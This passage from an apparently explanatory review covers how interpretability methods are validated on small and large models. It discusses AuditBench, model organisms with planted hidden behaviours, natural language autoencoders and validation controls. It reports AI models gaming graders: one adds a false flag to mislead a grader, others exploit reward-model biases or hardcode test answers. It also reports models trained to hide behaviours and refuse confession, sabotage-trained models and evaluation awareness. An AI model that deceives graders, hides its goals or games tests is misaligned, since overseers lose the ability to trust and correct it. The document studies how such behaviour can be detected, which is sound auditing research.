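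| Mythos Preview added a false "no macro used" flag to mislead a grader | The transcript contained both the macro and the flag | The motive |
| A specially trained Haiku 3.5 exploited known biases in the system that scored it | Researchers had trained it to do so | Whether the description came from the activation or from the describer's own memory |

The last case comes closest to having ground truth in a large model. An AI agent with the autoencoder could discover the hidden objective without access to the training data, while agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do better than agents without them. However, the describing model began as a copy of the misaligned one, so its weights already held information about the biases. The results also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general objective.

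Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, has no such answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the resulting descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on ten of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed openly. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model is suspicious.

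Editing the descriptions gave some causal evidence. For the couplet about a rabbit, the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The method takes a lot of compute, which limits how widely it can be used. After the initial training on summaries, training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took another 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

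### Interpretability results in system cards

A *system card* is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described the model as its most capable to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the analysis used a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model and gradients to find latents that affected its behaviour, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

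Labels like these are hard to check. Outsiders can judge from a transcript whether an action broke a rule, but a latent labelled "guilt" might respond to the topic of wrongdoing without representing the model's view of its own conduct. The analysis shows that developers now use interpretability methods on frontier models, but not that the methods give correct results there.

### Changing the model to suit the method

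Another strategy is to train models that are easier to interpret. Training a *weight-sparse transformer* forces most of its weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could capture when each remaining weight matters. One of their two sparse models was trained on Python code and had about 99% of its weights set to zero. The other was trained on simple stories and had about 98% set to zero. Each still had tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

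For each weight in a sample, the researchers removed it, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small program to identify such tokens. They then restored the weight only at the tokens the program identified. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010 and restoring it at those tokens reduces the rise to 0.002, restoring it there has recovered 80% of the effect. A program passed if restoring the weight at the tokens it identified recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

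| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights with reliable descriptions from 1.5% to 9.6%, although most nonzero weights still had no adequate description. The drop from the first column to the last shows that automatic descriptions can mislead unless they are tested repeatedly on new text. For Pythia, 12% of the weights appeared to have a good description, but almost none of these descriptions passed the repeated tests.

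Sparsity makes a model less capable for its size. The story model keeps a dense output layer to recover some of that capability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their procedure to frontier models once someone finds an equally interpretable way to divide up dense weights, so their results do not yet show how to explain existing frontier models.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built interpretability into a larger model, Steerling-8B. Their company, Guide Labs, used an automatic labelling system to mark more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Before the output layer, the 8-billion-parameter model divides its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The score for each possible next token is then an exact sum:

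score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

If the concept "legal language" adds 2 to the score of the word "plaintiff", suppressing that concept removes exactly 2 at this step. This makes the final step easy to inspect and edit. It does not explain how the earlier layers identified the text as legal, so researchers still have to trace the circuits.

The interpretability constraints appear to reduce capability moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, but those models had used 2 to 16 times more training compute, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the constraints. In a separate comparison of models with and without the concept layer, the penalty from the layer was small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and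 colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in frontier-sized models.

### Where size may help

Madsen and colleagues found that all their interpretability measures improved with training compute. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, relied less on the remainder and separated known concepts from unknown ones more cleanly. Trends fitted to small models also closely predicted three of the four measures for Steerling-8B. This is a direct success in extrapolating from small models to a larger one, but it covers only models trained to have this structure and measures the company chose.

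Stronger models may also be better at describing their own activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the activations to hold certain information, such as traits of a user, and tested whether the descriptions included it. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five such tests, although it explained less of the variance than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models. The three autoencoders had different amounts of training, so the comparison was not controlled.

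## How to build a validation pipeline

Researchers test interpretability methods on small models first because they can check the answers there. A method that gets those answers wrong deserves little trust on models where the answers can't be checked, though it may have failed only because the small model is unrealistic. Passing the test is a much weaker reason to accept a method than failing is to reject it.

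### How much a small test can establish

Failing a test on a small model can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of new methods would work on large models. Of these, 95% pass the small-model test, but so do 60% of the methods that would not work. Passing then raises the chance that a method works from 30% to only about 40%, while failing lowers it to about 5%.

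If the small model is so unrealistic that only 70% of the good methods pass, passing raises the chance that a method is good to 33%, and failing lowers it only to 24%. The test is then nearly useless whether a method passes or fails, although the answer key is as exact as before.

Results on test models can mislead in either direction. Stochastic parameter decomposition passed its tests on bottleneck networks but then had problems on language models. Edge attribution patching did poorly on semi-synthetic models, possibly because those models had unusually small slopes. The assumed ground truth can also be wrong, as in the dispute over what the 100-function regression network computes. Starting small was justified for influence functions, which already failed to predict the results of retraining in small regression networks.

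### Two views of what to study

Defenders of small models point out that science rarely starts with the most complicated object available. Mendel worked out the rules of heredity with peas, whose traits were easy to count and cross. In a small network, researchers can trace the whole computation and learn what a good explanation looks like, then check which principles hold in larger models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a product of this approach, in which a hypothesis about features led to a toy experiment and then to a practical tool. The paper presents the approach as attractive, but the example only partly supports it, because researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find the features that language models use.

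The comparison with model organisms in biology has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists think of these organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how they represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, which gives researchers a reason to expect shared mechanisms. A regression transformer and a language model share an architecture but usually not a task or training data, so researchers have to argue for a shared mechanism case by case.

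AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the goal of explaining models mechanistically. The essay compares large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. It argues that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where the danger often lies. As an example, it cites a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

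The argument about length is a persuasive objection to explaining a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. An account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" can be short because it doesn't have to summarise everything else the model can do. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, but the essay's alternative also needs validation, because a pattern can be mislabelled "honesty" just as a circuit diagram can be wrong.

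### Seven stages

A sensible pipeline starts with the cheapest tests and moves towards the conditions in which people will use the method.

| Stage | What a failure would refute | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the assumption | The method makes a testable claim | An outsider could say which result would count as a failure |
| 2. Exact regression | The derivation and the code are right | The estimates match the exact answer, or a known formula explains the gap |
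| 3. Synthetic data of increasing difficulty | The method tolerates more dimensions, overlap, correlation and depth | Researchers know where each property breaks the method |
| 4. Semi-synthetic models | The method works on realistic weights | It finds the known circuit better than simple baselines do |
| 5. Small language models with controlled retraining | The method identifies what the model learned from | Removing the data it selects does more damage than removing similar random data |
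| 6. Open models of several sizes | The results hold across sizes and designs | Results from the smaller models predict the result for the largest |
| 7. Large models with planted behaviours | The method helps people who do not know the answer | A separate team does better with it than without it, for several kinds of training |

Once developers name the assumption behind a method, they can tell which later stages matter. Influence functions assume that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, so their developers should schedule an early test on models whose training has not converged. Developers can skip the fifth stage if they make no claims about training data.

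Testing a method against exact regression takes seconds and catches programming errors. It can also expose errors in an approximation, such as the leverage error in the line fitted to three points, but passing the test is only a minimal requirement.

In the third stage, researchers should change one property at a time. Suppose a method finds 95% of the features in an easy dataset, but only 60% after researchers double the number of features and add correlations between them. They can't tell from this result which change caused the drop. If the method finds 93% with more features alone and 91% with correlations alone, most of the drop comes from combining them, so pairs of properties are also worth testing.

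The researchers should continue testing until the method fails, because knowing where it fails is more useful than knowing that it passed. If a method fails at an average overlap of 0.3 and a language model probably has 0.15, the method has some margin. If nobody can estimate the property in a language model, the margin is unknown, and the researchers should say so. Raising the number of parts from 20 to 10,000 in a synthetic network might have exposed the weakness of random removal before anyone decomposed a language model. SynthSAEBench suits this stage because users can set many of these properties.

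If a method fails on semi-synthetic models such as those in InterpBench, researchers should find out why before discarding it, because these models may have quirks that language models lack. In the sixth stage, researchers should write down their prediction for the largest model before testing it. They should also include several model families, because the design of the attention heads can matter more than model size.

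When a method fails at a late stage, researchers should try to reproduce the failure at an earlier one, where repairing the method takes less compute. If they cannot reproduce it, the small models lack some property that matters, and the next version of the test should include that property.

### Planted behaviours

In the last stage, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. AI researchers call the trained model a *model organism*. It provides ground truth about that one behaviour, in a model too large for researchers to have ground truth about the rest. The teams must be separate because someone who knows the answer can easily read it into a vague result.

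In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the model's hidden goal was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that graded its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the goal. The teams had several techniques available besides sparse autoencoders, so their success cannot be attributed to sparse autoencoders alone.

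People can play such a game only once, and there are too few expert auditors for a meaningful statistical comparison. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data helped most. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

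#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the versions on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved this way.

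Every version of the model was then trained not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of answers that gave nothing away. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used confessions marked as bad answers, which made the model more secretive.

Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each tool, and it could also chat with the model in every run. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if at least one was right. This standard is lenient, so the useful comparison is between each tool's results and those of the agent that could only chat.

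| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

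The three best tools were text completion, in which the model continues a piece of plain text; user sampling, in which it writes the user's next message; and prefilling, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. All three are *black-box* tools, which do not look inside the model. The five *white-box* tools, which do, were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and the *logit lens* (which converts activations from a middle layer into scores for possible next words). How much the white-box tools helped on average depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

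| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | about +1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Someone who had tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that looking inside the model helps, but that success did not carry over to the other three kinds. The best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, had a similar weakness. It succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on plain-text documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and with KTO.

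An investigating agent can also fail to use the relevant evidence a tool finds. On a model that had learned to hardcode the answers to programming tests, sparse autoencoders found latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sparse autoencoders helped more with a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising detection from one run in 16 to eight, though activation oracles raised it to 14 and prefilling with a helper to 15. A fair test of a tool should therefore record both whether its output contains the clue and whether the investigator finds the behaviour.

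*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a later result on the same benchmark. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool had reached 58%, which makes the lead less clear.

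#### The same behaviour, trained differently

The AuditBench models differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, which could explain some of the variation. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two open models with about a billion parameters each. For each behaviour, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until nearly all the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often.

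The models varied widely in how easily white-box tools could detect the planted behaviour. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through extra training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues instead built the behaviour into one of the model's normal training stages, which is more realistic, it was usually among the hardest to find. Behaviours were also harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time on these models, compared with 41.1% on the models trained directly.

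The training methods that made detection easiest also varied by behaviour and sometimes between the two base models. A tool's score on a single model with a planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool works. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made in many different ways, including imitators, and always matching the strength of the behaviour. They also found that most of the good results depended on comparing the trained model with the original, and many frontier models have no such original.

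#### Testing whether the tool adds anything

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) came closest to putting a narrow regression task inside a language model. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named inputs. Each copy followed a hidden decision rule that used one to four of the inputs. Some copies gave correct explanations of their decisions, some gave none, and some confidently cited the wrong inputs.

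An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
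| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, using a vote of decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than examining its internals. When it didn't, only RelP and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each input affects the output, gave a consistent advantage. Zhong and colleagues found that RelP's scores depended mainly on whether an input was part of the hidden rule, while scores from sparse autoencoders and the logit lens hardly depended on this.

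The last row weakens the case for RelP. It comes from a simple program that found decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their votes. When the model gave false explanations, this program came within 0.2 points of RelP without using the model's internals. However, the program had the advantage of being built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree.

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible but not certain, because the sparse autoencoders came from a collection made for the original Gemma models and may have had no latent for a rule the model learned later.

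### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

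The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation and access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. All three tools had helped to find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The result is more credible because some of the researchers had helped to develop two of the tools.

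Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an unremarkable part of the prompt. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included that connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

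The experiment let the tools read activations but not change them, so it is not evidence against ablation or steering. It also covered only behaviours that someone could explain by editing a prompt, where interpretability tools are least necessary. But an investigation costs only $1–2, so there is little reason to leave natural behaviours out of a pipeline.

### Controls

Each control rules out one way a method could produce a good result without being correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper lists several interpretability methods that likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing every finding against a specific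 alternative.

One control is to run the method on a randomly initialised network. If the method finds the same "mechanism" before and after training, the model did not learn that mechanism. Heap and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which performed poorly on it. Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a method can find a pattern where none exists. A linear probe on 768-dimensional activations can almost always separate 700 examples perfectly, even with random labels, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence of a real pattern. On new examples, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training examples into the test.

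Simple baselines show whether a complicated method was necessary. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used several interpretability methods to steer four language models towards chosen topics. The methods worked inconsistently across topics and models, and often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

A baseline can also be a guess made without the interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have given hints. Still, a tool adds little if its suggestions could be guessed without it.

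Researchers also need models without the behaviour, to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

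Using several random seeds for the model, the tool and the investigator shows how much of a result is due to chance. With 16 investigations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so a difference between six successes and eight could easily be due to chance. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of models with the training data in different orders and found that the results changed little, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between their training methods.

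Finally, researchers should fix their predictions and criteria in advance. Someone who runs 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required in advance that a planted behaviour appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in the original model. It checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, and only seven passed. If an auditor failed to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the reason might be that the model barely showed it.

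### How many methods a ranking needs

A pipeline can also test ranking transfer. Suppose that five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a small task and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a large one. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. Four of the methods move by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

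A Spearman correlation of 0.8 between the small-task and large-task rankings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five methods can be ranked in only 120 orders. One order matches the small-task ranking exactly, four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and three differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. A random order would therefore score 0.8 or higher about 7% of the time (8 of 120). The best method on the small task was also not the best on the large one.

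The evidence is weaker still if some of the methods were never likely to do well. If everyone already knew that the fourth and fifth methods would take the last two places on the large task, only 12 orders would be possible, and six of them would give a correlation of at least 0.8. Most of the score would then come from agreement about which methods are bad. With ten methods, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.8 less than 1% of the time, provided that the methods are distinct and not variants of one or two designs.
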